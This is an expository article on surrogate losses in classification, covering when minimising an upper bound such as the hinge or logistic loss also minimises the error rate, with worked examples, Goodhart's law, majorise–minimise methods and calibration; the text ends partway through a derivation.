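# Minimising an Upper Bound in Place of the Target: When Surrogate Losses Find the Right Optimum and When They Do Not

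## Proxies, target metrics and upper bounds

In machine learning, a surrogate loss is a quantity that a training program minimises because the quantity people care about is too hard to minimise directly. For example, users judge a spam filter by its error rate, the share of messages it puts in the wrong folder. Suppose the filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and files the message as spam when the total is above zero. Training adjusts these weights, usually by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if a weight moved slightly and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

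Gradient descent cannot minimise the error rate directly because the error rate's slope is zero almost everywhere. On 1,000 messages, the error rate can take only 1,001 values, so it stays flat except where it jumps from one value to another. If the weight of "free" rises from 1.30 to 1.31, for example, almost certainly no message's total crosses zero, and the error rate doesn't change. The training program therefore minimises another loss, one that falls gradually as the totals move in the right direction, and the program's builders hope that the error rate falls too.

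Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, point out that minimising the number of errors on a sample is computationally intractable for many kinds of model, and suggest that the lack of convexity is a source of the difficulty. A convex function is bowl-shaped, with no local dips above its lowest point, so a program that keeps going downhill ends up at the bottom. Support vector machines and boosting, two widely used families of classifier, both minimise convex surrogates. For some very rich sets of models, minimising a well-behaved surrogate on a sample also has a statistical advantage, because it comes with guarantees about new data that minimising the error count lacks.

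### Terms and formulas

The *target* T is the quantity one wants to make small, here the error rate. The *surrogate* S is the quantity that training minimises instead. Training produces a *scorer* f, a function that takes an input x, such as a message, and returns a number f(x). The decision depends only on the sign of f(x). The *model class* is the set of scorers the learner can choose from. For the filter above, it contains a scorer for every possible assignment of weights to words.

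Write the label y as +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The *margin* is the label times the score, m = y·f(x). It is positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size reflects how far the score lies from zero. A score of 3 gives a spam message a margin of 3 and a legitimate message a margin of −3. Three losses are functions of the margin alone:

- zero-one loss: 1 if m ≤ 0, and 0 if m > 0
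- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)
- base-2 logistic loss: log₂(1 + e^(−m))

The zero-one loss counts errors, treating a score of exactly zero as an error. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, and logistic regression uses the logistic loss.

| Margin | Zero-one | Hinge | Base-2 logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The hinge and logistic losses are at least as large as the zero-one loss at each of these margins and at every other margin. If m ≤ 0, the zero-one loss is 1. The hinge loss 1 − m is then at least 1, and e^(−m) is at least 1, so the logistic loss log₂(1 + e^(−m)) is at least log₂ 2 = 1. If m > 0, the zero-one loss is 0 and neither surrogate can be negative. With natural logarithms, the logistic loss at m = 0 would be only 0.69, so the bound would fail. Bartlett and colleagues rescale the logistic loss for this reason.

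The *risk* of a scorer f is its expected loss over all the messages the filter could receive, not only those in the training set. Under the zero-one loss, the risk T(f) is the probability of an error. Under the hinge loss, the risk S(f) is the expected value of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). Since the hinge loss is at least the zero-one loss on every message, S(f) ≥ T(f) for every scorer. The difference S(f) − T(f) is the *slack* at f.

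*Regret* measures how much worse a scorer is than the best one in the model class. If the best filter in the class misfiles 5% of messages and the trained filter misfiles 6%, the target regret is one percentage point. Surrogate regret is the same difference computed with S instead of T. Bartlett and colleagues call their version excess risk and compare the scorer with the best of all possible functions, whether or not it is in the model class. The two measures can differ greatly when the model class is small.

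Training can fall short even when the training loss is the target itself. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, split the shortfall into an approximation error (the model class lacks the best function), an estimation error (the training data are a finite sample) and an optimisation error (the algorithm stops short of the minimum). Replacing the target with a surrogate adds another source of error. If the learner knows the true distribution of messages and finds the exact minimiser of S in its model class, any remaining target regret relative to the best scorer in that class comes from the surrogate.

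### Goodhart's law

The general worry about optimising a stand-in has a name, and it comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets, each country choosing the measure of the money supply that had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the very measures that the banks had picked. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The wording most people know is from 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, in *'Improving ratings'*,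 a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is what training minimises, so in the terms used here it corresponds to the surrogate.)

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: choosing on an imperfect proxy also means choosing on the error in it. Picking basketball players by height alone is the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019).
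- *Extremal*: optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than an anemometer can register.
- *Causal*: an intervention changes the proxy without moving the goal. A teacher who alters the grades has not taught anyone anything.
- *Adversarial*: somebody else exploits the proxy. In the old and possibly untrue story, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

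*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to grouping regressional Goodhart with the other kinds, because it doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about.

Most of this analysis is not relevant to a surrogate loss. Manheim and Garrabrant assume a regulator who lacks the knowledge to act on the goal, but someone training a spam filter has the formula for the hinge loss, can count any filter's errors on labelled messages, and can prove an inequality between the two. Spammers adapt to filters, which changes the messages but not the inequality. Overoptimised reward models, where the proxy is itself learned from data, are a harder case. Even with a proven inequality, minimising the surrogate can pick the wrong filter.

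The reason is closest to the regressional mechanism. By definition S = T + slack, so a scorer can minimise S by having little slack rather than a low error rate. The analogy is limited because the regressional model treats the discrepancy as random noise, whereas slack is a fixed function of the scorer and can be largest exactly where the target is best. Noise alone often does little harm. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, pushing the proxy as high as possible is still the best policy. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, and that optimising the measure can become useless for the goal or even harmful to it when very large discrepancies are common enough.

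A small example, adapted from one that a reader posted under *Constructing Goodhart*, involves no noise or uncertainty. The goal is to maximise x + y, where x and y are non-negative and x² + y² is at most 2. The best choice is x = y = 1, for a total of 2. Suppose x alone is the proxy. Because y is never negative, x is a lower bound on x + y, which corresponds to an upper bound on a loss when the goal is to minimise. Maximising x gives x = √2 and y = 0, for a total of about 1.41. The gap between the proxy and the goal is 0 at the point that maximises the proxy and 1 at the point that maximises the goal.

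In the interior of that region, raising x improves the total without lowering y. At the edge, raising x further lowers y. The same kind of trade-off arises for scorers in a limited model class, because changing a weight to fix one message's score can make another's worse.

### What a bound certifies

An upper bound is still useful because a low surrogate value guarantees a low target value. Suppose a spam filter finishes training with an average hinge loss of 0.03 on 1,000 messages. Its error rate on those messages is then at most 3%, or 30 misfiled messages. The guarantee covers only the messages in the average, and extending it to future mail takes a separate statistical argument. For a spam filter the guarantee is a bit redundant, since anyone with the labels can count the errors. It is more useful where nobody can compute the target, such as the error rate of an image classifier under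 the worst possible small change to every image.

The average hinge loss gives an upper bound on the error rate but no lower bound. An average hinge loss of 0.40 shows that the error rate is at most 40%, but the true rate could be 2%.

Although S lies above T everywhere, the scorer with the lowest S does not necessarily have the lowest T. Lowering S limits how high T can be, but T can still rise within that limit. Suppose the learner must choose between two filters, A and B, on 100 messages.

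Filter A classifies 98 of 100 messages correctly with margins of at least 1, so their hinge loss is zero. It misclassifies the other two with margins of −19, for a loss of 20 each. Its average hinge loss is 40/100 = 0.40 and its error rate is 2%. Filter B misclassifies ten messages with margins of −0.5, for a loss of 1.5 each. It classifies twenty correctly with margins of 0.5, for a loss of 0.5 each, and the other seventy correctly with zero loss. Its average hinge loss is 25/100 = 0.25 and its error rate is 10%.

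Training on the hinge loss selects B, which makes five times as many errors as A. Both upper bounds are valid, since A's error rate is below 40% and B's is below 25%. But the slack, the gap between the bound and the error rate, is 0.38 for A and 0.15 for B, and this difference is larger than the difference in error rates.

A more extreme surrogate is one plus the filter's accuracy. The error rate never exceeds 1 and this surrogate is never less than 1, so it is an upper bound on the error rate for every filter. Minimising it selects the filter with the lowest accuracy. Nobody would train on it, but it is an upper bound, which is the only condition the tempting argument requires.

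A loss doesn't have to be an upper bound to succeed, either. The natural-log logistic loss is the base-2 version multiplied by a constant, about 0.69. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the scorers, so both versions have the same minimiser, although only the base-2 version is an upper bound on the zero-one loss. The logistic loss's success or failure at finding a good filter therefore can't be due to the bound.

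Teaching material often covers this only briefly. In the lecture slides *Statistical Learning Theory*, Kim (2021) describes the basic idea as minimising a convex upper bound of the classification error, and Zhang uses nearly the same words in *Chapter 12 Convex Relexation of ERM*. This accurately describes what practitioners do, and convexity explains why the minimisation is feasible. But a reader who stops there will probably assume that the upper bound is what makes the answer good. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan are more careful and write of a convex upper bound "or approximation".

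A bound compares S(f) with T(f) at one scorer, but choosing a scorer depends on differences between scorers, so the learner needs a link between regrets. Bartlett and colleagues therefore ask how large the target regret can be when the surrogate regret is small, rather than relying on the inequality S ≥ T. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) take the same approach to problems with more than two labels in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*. They report tighter guarantees than those from the common technique of bounding the zero-one loss by the surrogate, particularly when the learner can control the approximation error. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025), such results are plentiful for ordinary binary classification but scarcer when an adversary may perturb the inputs.

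The inequality S ≥ T alone guarantees that minimising S also minimises T only when the slack is zero at some optimal scorer. The example above doesn't meet this condition, because filter A, the better of the two, had a slack of 0.38.

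## When minimising an upper bound also minimises the target

The slack at the best scorer limits how much harm a surrogate can do. Let f* be a scorer in the model class that minimises the target T, let f_S be one that minimises the surrogate S, and write slack(f) for S(f) − T(f). Then

T(f_S) − T(f*) ≤ slack(f*) − slack(f_S) ≤ slack(f*).

The left side is the target regret that comes from training on S. The proof goes as follows.

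1. By the definition of slack, T(f_S) = S(f_S) − slack(f_S).
2. Since f_S minimises S, S(f_S) ≤ S(f*). Hence T(f_S) ≤ S(f*) − slack(f_S).
3. By the definition of slack again, S(f*) = T(f*) + slack(f*). Substituting this and subtracting T(f*) from both sides gives the first inequality.
4. Since S is an upper bound on T, slack(f_S) ≥ 0. Dropping that term gives the second inequality.

Steps 1 to 3 hold for any surrogate. Only step 4 uses the upper bound, and only at the scorer f_S. Mairal (2014), in *Incremental Majorization-Minimization Optimization with Application to Large-Scale Machine Learning*, uses the same chain of inequalities to analyse an optimisation algorithm, and so requires the surrogate to lie above the objective only at the surrogate's minimisers.

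For the two spam filters of the previous section, the slack was 0.38 for A (the better filter) and 0.15 for B (the one that training selects). The inequality therefore limits the regret to 0.38 − 0.15 = 0.23, while the actual regret was 0.08. The difference of 0.15 is the amount by which B beats A on the surrogate, which step 2 drops.

The proof works for every scorer f in the class, not just the optimal f*, so T(f_S) ≤ T(f) + slack(f) − slack(f_S) for every such f. The trained scorer is therefore at least as good on the target as any scorer in the class at which the bound has no slack.

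### Approximate minimisers

Real training stops a little short of the minimum. Suppose it returns a scorer f̂ whose surrogate value is within ε of the lowest possible. Step 2 then costs an extra ε, and the result is

T(f̂) − T(f*) ≤ slack(f*) − slack(f̂) + ε.

Sometimes no scorer attains the minimum, and scorers can only get closer to it. In that case, inf T and inf S denote the lowest values that the target and surrogate can approach. If the surrogate value of f̂ is within ε of inf S, then T(f̂) ≤ S(f̂) ≤ inf S + ε, so the target regret is at most (inf S − inf T) + ε. The bound is tight at the optimum exactly when inf S = inf T. If the slack tends to zero along scorers whose target value tends to inf T, their surrogate values also tend to inf T, and since S is never below inf T, the two infima are equal. Conversely, if inf S = inf T, scorers whose surrogate value approaches inf S have a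 target value between inf T and their surrogate value, so their slack tends to zero.

When inf S = inf T, subtracting this common value from both sides of T(f) ≤ S(f) shows that every scorer's target regret is at most its surrogate regret. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) describes such a linear relation as the best possible rate, and notes that the losses previously known to achieve it were either non-smooth, like the hinge loss, or non-convex.

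A low enough surrogate value guarantees a low regret, even when f* is unknown. The surrogate is an upper bound on the error rate, and a scorer's regret is never more than its error rate because error rates can't be negative.

### Three scorers

Suppose the model class contains just three scorers.

| Scorer | Target T | Surrogate S | Slack | S after the repair | S with equal slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
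| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The original surrogate is an upper bound at all three scorers, and it equals the target at C. Its minimiser is B, but the best scorer is A, so the regret is 0.20. The inequality bounds the regret by 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

If S(A) drops to 0.10 and the other values stay the same, the surrogate values become 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Training then selects A, and the regret is zero. The slack at B and C doesn't need to change, because a scorer's surrogate value is never below its target value, and the target values of B and C are already above 0.10.

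A second repair instead raises the slack to 0.50 at every scorer, as in the last column. Training again selects A, because adding a constant to the target does not change the order of the scorers. This equal-slack surrogate is looser than the original at B and C and no tighter at A, yet it selects the right scorer and the original does not. Tightening a surrogate that works, without loosening it anywhere, can therefore make it fail.

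Tightness at the trained scorer does not help either. Suppose the class contains only A, as in the original column, and a scorer D with T = S = 0.59. Training selects D, where the surrogate equals the error rate exactly, but D makes almost six times as many errors as A. Zero slack at f_S removes the only term in the inequality that could have reduced the limit on regret, so the regret can come close to the full slack(f*), here 0.49 out of 0.50.

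This matters because people can usually measure only the slack at the trained scorer. *Tighter Bounds for Structured Estimation* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2008), for example, plots how tight its bound is at the end of optimisation for different strengths of regularisation (a penalty on complicated scorers). Such a plot shows whether the final surrogate value is an accurate estimate of the final loss, but not whether another scorer in the class would have done better, which depends on the slack at a scorer nobody has found.

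There is usually more than one best scorer, which helps. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) defines the optimum as a set because a very large family of scoring functions can all achieve the best value of a classification or ranking metric. The inequality holds for each member of that family, so the member with the least slack sets the limit. If even one member has zero slack, every minimiser of S is optimal for T, however loose the bound is at the other members.

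### What "tight" can mean

In papers on surrogates, "tight" can mean several properties, most of which don't imply that the bound's minimiser is good for the target. The weakest is that the bound equals the target at one or more points, as the original surrogate does at C.

A more common meaning is that the bound is as close to the target as a convex function can be. No single convex upper bound is closest to the zero-one loss. The constant 1 has no slack at any margin m ≤ 0, but it is useless for training because it never falls. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so a convex function that equals 1 for all m ≤ 0 can't fall below 1 at positive margins. Any convex upper bound that decreases at positive margins must therefore keep rising as the margin becomes more negative. Making the hinge loss less steep reduces the slack at negative margins but adds slack at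 some positive ones. For example, replacing max(0, 1 − m) with max(0, 1 − m/2) lowers the loss from 2 to 1.5 at a margin of −1 and raises it from 0 to 0.5 at a margin of 1.

For structured estimation, where the output is a whole object such as an alignment of two proteins, Do and colleagues argued that loose convex bounds can lead to poor accuracy. With a convex bound, one badly wrong example can have an arbitrarily large loss. Their alternative extends the *ramp loss*, which for binary labels with margin m is min(1, max(0, 1 − m)), the hinge loss capped at 1. The ramp loss lies between the zero-one loss and the hinge loss at every margin, and it isn't convex.

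They compared the two kinds of bound on six standard multiclass datasets, with clean labels and with some of the labels shuffled. On the LETTER dataset with clean labels, the convex bound gave 76.8% accuracy and the ramp loss 78.6%. With 20% of the labels shuffled, the convex bound gave 50.1% and the ramp loss 63.0%. On the DNA dataset the difference at 20% was small, 83.1% against 83.5%. On clean data the convex bound was often slightly ahead, though not significantly. This is decent evidence that looseness in the bound on badly misclassified examples does harm when the labels are noisy. It isn't a clean test of tightness at the optimum, because the ramp loss also changes how strongly the regularisation acts and the algorithm reaches only a local minimum.

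McAllester and Keshet (2011), in *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss*, point out that tightness is a limited justification for a loss, because the tightest upper bound on the task loss is the task loss itself. Nobody can train on the task loss directly, so it is more useful to ask where a trainable surrogate exceeds it.

*Multi-LLM Query Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the gap between a bound and its target at a fixed point from what it calls optimisation-level tightness. The paper seeks the cheapest plan for querying several language models that keeps the probability of a wrong final answer below a tolerance α. Because the true error probability is awkward to work with, the paper replaces it with an upper bound built from standard probability inequalities. Any plan that meets the tolerance under the bound also meets it in reality, but the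 bound could exclude cheaper plans that meet it too. The paper therefore compares the cost of the optimal plan under the bound with the cost of the optimal plan under the true error probability, instead of comparing the bound with the error probability itself.

The true optimum needs a number of queries that grows like log(1/α), and compensating for the looseness of the bound adds only about log log(1/α) rounds. Ignoring constants, these numbers are roughly 14 and 2.6 at α = 10⁻⁶, and 28 and 3.3 at α = 10⁻¹², so the relative overhead shrinks towards zero as the tolerance α gets stricter. For any fixed plan, the true error probability and its upper bound may still differ a lot.

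Zhong (2025), in the thesis *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, uses "tight" in yet another sense, to describe an inequality between surrogate regret and target regret that cannot be improved without further assumptions about the data. An inequality can be tight in this sense even when the surrogate is far above the target.

### Tight at the current iterate

Majorise–minimise algorithms use upper bounds in a way that does come with a guarantee, though a weaker one than people sometimes assume. They don't fix one surrogate in advance. At step n the algorithm has a current scorer f_n and builds a new surrogate g_n that satisfies two conditions, which *MM Algorithms for Geometric and Signomial Programming* (2010) states as follows (in the notation used here):

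- g_n(f_n) = T(f_n), so the bound touches the objective at the current scorer;
- g_n(f) ≥ T(f) for every other scorer f.

The algorithm minimises g_n, takes the minimiser as f_{n+1}, and starts again. The objective T is usually itself a training loss, since building these bounds requires something better behaved than an error count. Each step satisfies

T(f_{n+1}) ≤ g_n(f_{n+1}) ≤ g_n(f_n) = T(f_n),

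so the objective never goes up. This is the slack inequality with the current scorer in the place of f*. The slack there is zero, so the new scorer is at least as good as the current one. *Independent Vector Analysis via Log-Quadratically Penalized Quadratic Minimization* (2020) adds that the algorithm doesn't even have to minimise g_n fully, because any step that lowers it has the same effect.

Many familiar methods fit this description. Mairal lists gradient-based methods, boosting, and the expectation-maximisation algorithm that statisticians use for models with unobserved variables.

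The guarantee doesn't extend to the global optimum, as a one-parameter example shows. Suppose T has a shallow valley at x = 1, where its value is 0.3, and a deeper one at x = −1, where its value is 0.1, and that its second derivative never exceeds 2. A standard upper bound at the current point x′ is the parabola that matches the value and slope of T at x′ and has second derivative 2. At x′ = 1 the slope of T is zero, so the parabola is 0.3 + (x − 1)². Its minimum is at x = 1, so the algorithm stays there. At the better point x = −1, the parabola has the value 4.3, a slack of 4.2.

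Mairal's analysis generalises this pattern. When the difference between surrogate and objective is smooth, and both it and its gradient are zero at the current point, the slack at another point grows at most with the square of the distance. The new scorer's objective value is therefore at most slightly higher than that of any nearby scorer, but may be much higher than that of a distant one. For non-convex objectives, Mairal proves that the objective values decrease and that the sequence approaches the condition for a *stationary point*, where no direction decreases the objective to first order. That point is usually a local minimum, but *Independent Vector Analysis* notes that counterexamples exist.

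If T is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, and Mairal's bound on the gap between T and its minimum after n steps is 2LR²/(n + 2). L limits how fast the slack's gradient can change, and R limits how far the iterates can be from a minimiser. Without convexity, tightness at each iterate would not be enough to guarantee a global optimum.

Do and colleagues' training method uses upper bounds at two levels. The ramp loss is a difference of two convex functions. Their algorithm replaces the subtracted function with a linear approximation at the current scorer, which gives a convex upper bound on the ramp loss, then minimises that bound and repeats. Each round lowers the regularised ramp objective or leaves it unchanged. The ramp loss is itself an upper bound on the target loss, and the descent argument does not rule out a rise in the target loss in a given round. In their plots,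 the original convex bound increases while the ramp bound decreases.

### The scale of the scores

Multiplying every weight of a linear spam filter by 10 makes every score ten times as large but changes no score's sign, so the filter puts every message in the same folder as before. A ranking would also stay the same, because multiplying all scores by a positive number keeps their order. The target therefore has the same value for every scorer α·f with α > 0. The surrogate generally changes with α, so the slack does too.

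A filter might classify 98 of 100 messages correctly, each with a margin of 0.2, and misclassify the other two, each with a margin of −0.2.

| Scale α | Error rate | Average ramp loss | Average hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.804 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

At the original scale, both surrogates are very loose, almost entirely because of messages that the filter classifies correctly by a small margin. Multiplying the scores by 5 raises those margins to 1 and reduces their loss to zero. This removes all the slack in the ramp loss, because a misclassified message has a ramp loss of exactly 1 at any scale. With the hinge loss, larger scores increase the loss on the two misclassified messages, and the slack starts growing again. Raising the scale can bring the hinge loss to zero only if the filter makes no mistakes.

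With finitely many messages and no margin equal to zero, some finite scale α makes the ramp loss exactly tight. If the distribution contains correctly classified messages with margins arbitrarily close to zero, no finite scale is enough, but the slack tends to zero as α grows. McAllester and Keshet prove this limit for the structured ramp loss as well. Tightness at the optimum is defined through sequences to cover this case. The scorers α·f* all have the best target value, and their slack tends to zero as α grows, even if it is positive for every finite α.

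In practice, regularisation keeps the scale down, typically through a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, which discourages large scores. As McAllester and Keshet observe, adding such a penalty to the task loss itself would be pointless, because scaling all the weights towards zero would remove the penalty without changing any output.

They prove that, as the number of training examples goes to infinity, training on the ramp loss with a suitably weighted penalty approaches the lowest task loss any linear predictor can achieve. The theorem strictly applies to a predictor that multiplies the learned weights by a slowly growing factor and then adds random noise to them. They also state that no convex surrogate can have this property for linear predictors, because outliers can shift the learned weights without affecting which weights are best for the task.

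The theorem assumes that the learner finds the minimiser of a non-convex objective, which is hard to do. The gap between the ramp loss and the target loss does not move the minimiser, but the ramp loss is hard to minimise. The hinge loss is easier to minimise, but its gap can move the minimiser away from that of the target.

### Tightness at each input

So far the slack has been an average over all inputs, but Zhong treats a case in which the condition holds at each input separately. For a single input x, let η be the probability that its label is +1. The *conditional risk* of a score s at x is the expected loss at x, which is η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s) when the loss φ is a function of the margin. For the zero-one loss, the lowest achievable conditional risk is the smaller of η and 1 − η, because even the best decision is wrong whenever the less likely label occurs.

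Now suppose that S is an upper bound on T and that, at every input, the lowest conditional risk the model class can achieve is the same for the surrogate as for the target. Call the average of these lowest values c. Subtracting c from both sides of T(f) ≤ S(f) gives

T(f) − c ≤ S(f) − c.

If one scorer in the class is best at every input at once, for each of the two losses, then c equals both inf T and inf S, and the line above states that target regret is at most surrogate regret. For a restricted class, c may be lower than what any single scorer achieves on average. The differences inf T − c and inf S − c are the *minimisability gaps*, and Zhong's general statement carries them along as correction terms:

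target regret ≤ surrogate regret + (inf S − c) − (inf T − c).

The c's cancel, so at an exact minimiser of S the regret is at most inf S − inf T, as before. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out that conditional and expected loss are equal when the distribution has only one input, so both corrections are then zero.

Zhong fairly calls these the "trivial cases", since the proof is one subtraction once the hypothesis is assumed. Zhong's example is the ρ-margin loss, a ramp loss that reaches zero at margin ρ instead of 1. Take an input with η = 0.8 and ρ = 1. A score of 1 has loss 0 when the label is +1 and loss 1 when it is −1, so the conditional risk is 0.2, the same as for the zero-one loss.

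That calculation needs a class whose scores can reach 1 at the input in question. If restrictions on the weights limit the score there to at most 0.5, the lowest conditional risk is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the two values no longer match. For linear scorers with a bias term (a constant added to every score), Zhong requires that the bias be allowed to reach ρ, which lets the scores reach ρ at every input. If the bias has a smaller limit B, a regret bound still holds, but its surrogate side is multiplied by ρ/B, which is 2 when ρ = 1 and B = 0.5.

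### Loose bounds that still work

If an upper bound is tight at the target's minimiser, minimising the bound also minimises the target, but this tightness isn't necessary. In the three-scorer table, A would have minimised S for any value of S(A) below 0.40, so the bound could have exceeded the target value of 0.10 by almost 0.30 at A.

Positive slack at every optimal scorer therefore removes the guarantee, but it does not prove that the surrogate fails. Proving failure requires a positive lower bound on target regret that holds even as surrogate regret goes to zero. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) builds a framework for this using the smallest excess target loss among all outputs whose excess surrogate loss is at most ε. If that value stays positive as ε shrinks, even perfect optimisation of the surrogate leaves excess target loss.

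The hinge loss is the standard example of a loose bound that can work. At the input with η = 0.8, its lowest conditional risk is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, at a score of 1. This is twice the target's minimum of 0.2, so the hypothesis of the trivial cases fails, but the minimising score has the right sign. Zhong shows that, if the bias can reach at least 1, one can subtract the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η from the hinge risk and still have an upper bound on the error rate. At this input the subtraction reduces 0.4 to 0.2, which leaves no slack at the best score. The subtracted quantity depends on the data and not on the scorer, so subtracting it does not change the minimiser. Calibration means that near-minimisers of the surrogate at a single input are also near-minimisers of the target there. It covers such cases without reference to slack.

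## Binary classification: a loose bound with the right minimiser

At the input whose label is +1 with probability η = 0.8, the base-2 logistic loss is an even looser bound than the hinge loss, and the score that minimises it also has the right sign. The table gives the expected loss at that input for several scores. From here on, a score of zero counts as a decision for −1 instead of an error for both labels.

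| Score s | Zero-one | Hinge | Base-2 logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.61 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.740 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.2 | 0.477 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.936 |

Between −1 and 1 the expected hinge loss is 0.8(1 − s) + 0.2(1 + s) = 1 − 0.6s, which falls until s = 1. Beyond that point the loss on the positive label is zero, while the negative label's term, 0.2(1 + s), keeps growing. The expected logistic loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, at 1/(1 + e^(−s)) = 0.8, so s = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4. Its value there is 0.722, the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) gives the best score for every η, which is the sign of 2η − 1 for the hinge loss and ln(η/(1 − η)) for the logistic loss. Both are positive exactly when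 η is above one half.

At η = 0.8, every positive score is optimal for the target, but the slack at these scores is at least 0.2 for the hinge loss and 0.52 for the logistic loss, so neither bound is tight at the optimum. The slack inequality still guarantees the right decision, because a wrong one would raise the error rate by 0.6, which is more than either minimum slack. At η = 0.6 the inequality no longer guarantees this, because a wrong decision raises the error rate by only 0.2, while the smallest slack is 0.4 for the hinge loss and 0.57 for the logistic loss. Minimising either loss still gives a positive score.

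Something other than the bound must explain this. *A note on margin-based loss functions in classification* (2004) states that the upper-bound motivation "cannot explain the statistical properties of the classification procedures".

### Calibration and consistency

For a margin loss φ, let H(η) be the lowest expected surrogate loss at an input over all scores, and let H⁻(η) be the lowest over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. Bartlett and colleagues call φ *calibrated* if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than one half. The condition excludes one half because both signs are equally good there. At η = 0.8, H⁻ is 1 for both the hinge and logistic losses, while H is 0.4 for the hinge and 0.722 for the logistic.

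The definition uses a gap instead of the sign of the minimiser because some losses have no minimiser. One example is the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(m), which is calibrated but not convex. At η = 0.8 its expected value is 1 − 0.6·tanh(s), which falls towards 0.4 as the score s grows but never reaches it. The expected value is at least 1 for every score of zero or below, so any score that brings it below 1 has the right sign.

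Calibration is defined at a single input and *consistency* over the whole distribution. A surrogate is consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of scorers that drives the surrogate regret to zero also drives the target regret to zero. Both regrets compare the scorer with the best of all possible functions.

For binary classification with margin losses, the two properties are equivalent. Suppose calibration fails at some η, and consider a distribution with a single input whose label probability is η. Then some sequence of scores, each zero or of the wrong sign, has expected surrogate loss tending to H(η). The surrogate regret tends to zero along this sequence, but a learner that predicts the wrong label every time has an error rate |2η − 1| above the best possible. The other direction follows from the regret conversion below.

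Zhang proved a conversion from surrogate regret to target regret for convex losses that meet a growth condition. Bartlett and colleagues found the weakest condition under which such a conversion exists. Steinwart (2007) developed general tools that also cover problems with more than two labels.

### Which convex losses are calibrated

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex margin loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. The hinge loss satisfies both conditions, since its kink is at 1 and its slope at zero is −1.

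To see why the test works, take an input with η above one half. The expected loss is η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s), and its slope at s = 0 is (2η − 1)·φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative, so is this slope, and some small positive score has a strictly lower expected loss than zero. Since the expected loss is convex, every negative score has an expected loss at least as high as zero does. Hence H⁻(η) = φ(0), which is strictly higher than the expected loss at that positive score. The same argument with the signs reversed covers η below one half.

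A kink at zero breaks this. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0. It is strictly convex, always decreasing, and an upper bound on the zero-one loss. At an input with η = 0.6, consider a small step from zero in each direction:

- To the right, the positive label's loss falls at rate 0.6 × 1 and the negative label's loss rises at rate 0.4 × 2, for a net increase of 0.2 per unit.
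- To the left, the positive label's loss rises at rate 0.6 × 2 and the negative label's loss falls at rate 0.4 × 1, for a net increase of 0.8 per unit.

So the best score is exactly zero. Slightly negative scores bring the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, but they all predict the wrong class. The best score is also zero at every other input with η between 1/3 and 2/3, so a spam filter trained on this loss could misjudge every moderately ambiguous message, even with unlimited data.

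Bartlett and colleagues show that any calibrated loss becomes an upper bound on the zero-one loss when multiplied by a suitable constant. For convex losses, dividing by φ(0) is enough, because a non-negative φ with a negative slope at zero has φ(0) > 0 and φ(m) ≥ φ(0) for every m ≤ 0. A loss can be an upper bound without being calibrated, as the loss with the kink shows. The losses in common use are calibrated, so they are all upper bounds up to a constant, which makes it easy to credit their success to the bound instead of to calibration.

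### Converting surrogate regret into target regret

Consistency guarantees that target regret goes to zero as surrogate regret does, but it gives no rate. A learner with finite data needs to know how large the target regret can be for a given surrogate regret.

Write θ = |2η − 1| for the extra error that a wrong decision causes at an input (0.6 when η = 0.8). For a convex calibrated loss, the same decision costs at least H⁻ − H in surrogate regret, which is

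ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

Inputs with the right decision add nothing to the target regret and can only add to the surrogate regret. The function ψ is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Averaging over all inputs therefore gives

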